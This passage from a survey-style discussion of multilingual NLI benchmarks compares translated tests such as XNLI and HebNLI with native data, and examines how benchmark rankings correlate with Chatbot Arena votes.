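Evidence from translated NLI data is scarcer. Translated pairs already have a practical use in Hebrew, where researchers have filtered out bad matches between a database of facts and ordinary text with models trained on HebNLI. Keinan and Tsarfaty's experiments give some idea of the risk, because two parts of HEntailment pair Hebrew articles with their summaries, and the results for these parts can be compared with the benchmark score.

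Fine-tuning on HebNLI, a translated benchmark, raised the average score there but lowered the three strongest models' scores on native pairs. On the two summary collections, their scores fell by 0.31 to 0.46.

Article length may be part of the problem, as it was in English, but the same models also lost 0.26 to 0.36 on paraphrases, where both texts are single sentences. The different convention for neutral pairs, described earlier, probably matters more. The article-summary pairs also only partly represent real summary errors, because a program assembled the contradictions and neutral pairs.

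### Benchmark rankings and human votes

A broader way to test a benchmark is to ask whether it ranks models as users do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, ranked 30 language models by their scores on several benchmarks. They compared each ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

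ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 0.233 | 0.235 | 0.410 | 0.483 | 0.588 |
| MMLU (exams), translated by machine | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.345 | 0.303 |
| GlobalMMLU (exams), translated by people | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.395 | 0.349 | 0.331 |
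| XQuAD (finding answers in a text) | 0.110 | – | 0.301 | 0.225 | 0.154 |
| ARC (school science), translated by machine | 0.818 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.803 |
| MGSM (arithmetic problems) | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.798 | 0.711 |

Wu and colleagues also tested the models on CMMLU, which consists of questions from real Chinese exams. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.682 with the votes, compared with 0.473 and 0.487 for the two Chinese translations of MMLU. They conclude that translated benchmarks often miss features of language and culture that affect people's judgements.

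This comparison is weak support for that claim, though the claim may be true. With 30 models, the 95% range is roughly 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.14 to 0.71 for the machine-translated MMLU. The ranges overlap considerably, although a proper test would have to account for the same models being tested on both. CMMLU also has different questions, so its advantage could come from their subjects or difficulty.

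What a benchmark tests seems to matter far more than whether someone translated it. In the table, ARC, which was translated with Google Translate, matches the votes better than the native Chinese exam does. HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning also translated by Google, has correlations of 0.68 to 0.81 in the four European languages. The human-translated GlobalMMLU has correlations less than 0.03 higher than those of the machine-translated MMLU in every language.

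XNLI's correlations are low, especially in Chinese and French, but they are also imprecise. The range is about −0.14 to 0.55 for Chinese and 0.29 to 0.78 for Russian, so the differences between languages may be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that translation errors do more harm in tasks that depend on fine points of language. The French correlation doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is practically the same as the Chinese one even though translation seems to have done less damage in French. In the relabelling study by Conneau and colleagues, people confirmed almost as many labels in French as in English.

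The correlation for English is missing. If scores on XNLI's original English pairs correlated just as poorly with Chatbot Arena votes, translation could not explain the poor correlation. There is some reason to expect this. Madaan and colleagues examined a strong model's supposed errors on MultiNLI and found every label open to some dispute. Among good models, a higher score on such items may depend on matching the crowd workers' habits, which Chatbot Arena voters would not notice or reward.

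The votes are an imperfect standard too. Wu and colleagues sorted 10,000 user requests in each of six languages, including English, and found that 30–45% were writing tasks and only 3–7% were mathematics. Yet the arithmetic benchmark has some of the highest correlations in the table, probably because models that are good at arithmetic are good at many other things. A low correlation therefore shows that XNLI is a poor guide to which chatbot people will like, but it doesn't show whether XNLI measures inference.

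### Other evidence on translated tests

Kuulmets and Fishel (2023) provide more direct evidence, because they compare a translated Estonian question-answering test with native data for the same task. According to Keinan and Tsarfaty's summary, the translated test overestimates how well models do on native Estonian. In Basque, fine-tuned models also did worse on the native test. The Estonian study covers only one task in one language, so it can't establish how large the overestimate is elsewhere.

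Keinan and Tsarfaty also cite Skorobogat and colleagues (2026), who find that the multilingual benchmarks used for leading models measure mathematical reasoning and factual recall more than proficiency in the languages. ARC and MGSM scores correlate highly with users' votes, but the tests may still be insensitive to clumsy Swahili or Chinese if they measure abilities that a model has in every language. XNLI might then be a better test of language even if it predicts votes less well, though nobody has shown that it is.

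Issaka and colleagues (2026) find that how well a model translates predicts how well it performs on other multilingual tasks, and propose using translation as a quick first check before more expensive tests. This is compatible with the criticisms of XNLI. A model that translates well probably knows the language well, but a test built from translated sentences may still be a poor sample of that language. The finding would be weaker if many of the other tasks were themselves translated, because skill with translated text could then raise both results.

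### Who still reports NLI scores

Developers used to routinely report NLI scores when they announced a new language model. Madaan and colleagues found that this had largely stopped by November 2024. GPT-3 was then the only major large language model that had been released with an NLI score, and that score covered just one part of ANLI. The score was low, and GPT-3's developers concluded that NLI was difficult for general-purpose models.

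Researchers kept using the benchmarks. More than 600 publications cited MultiNLI in 2024, and some reported low XNLI scores for GPT-3.5. Wu and colleagues included XNLI in their comparison, which shows that it still counted as a widely used multilingual test in 2025. XNLI relies on translation, but 61.4% of the multilingual benchmarks in their survey of papers from 2021 to 2024 were not translated at all, and 13.2% were translated by people.

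In the Hebrew experiments with models released in 2026, Gemma 4 31B had a macro-F1 score of 0.863 on HebNLI, a machine translation of MultiNLI, while the much smaller DictaLM 3.0 1.7B scored 0.514. Neither model was fine-tuned. The benchmark still separates strong models from weak ones, but it may have little room left to separate strong models from each other, because people often disagree about MultiNLI's labels even in the original English.

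Two commercial models prompted without examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, scored 0.788 and 0.728 on the 315 HEntailment pairs that two Hebrew speakers had labelled. The speakers scored 0.822 and 0.890. Both the models and the speakers did worst on contradictions, so some of the models' shortfall probably comes from doubtful labels in the new benchmark as well.
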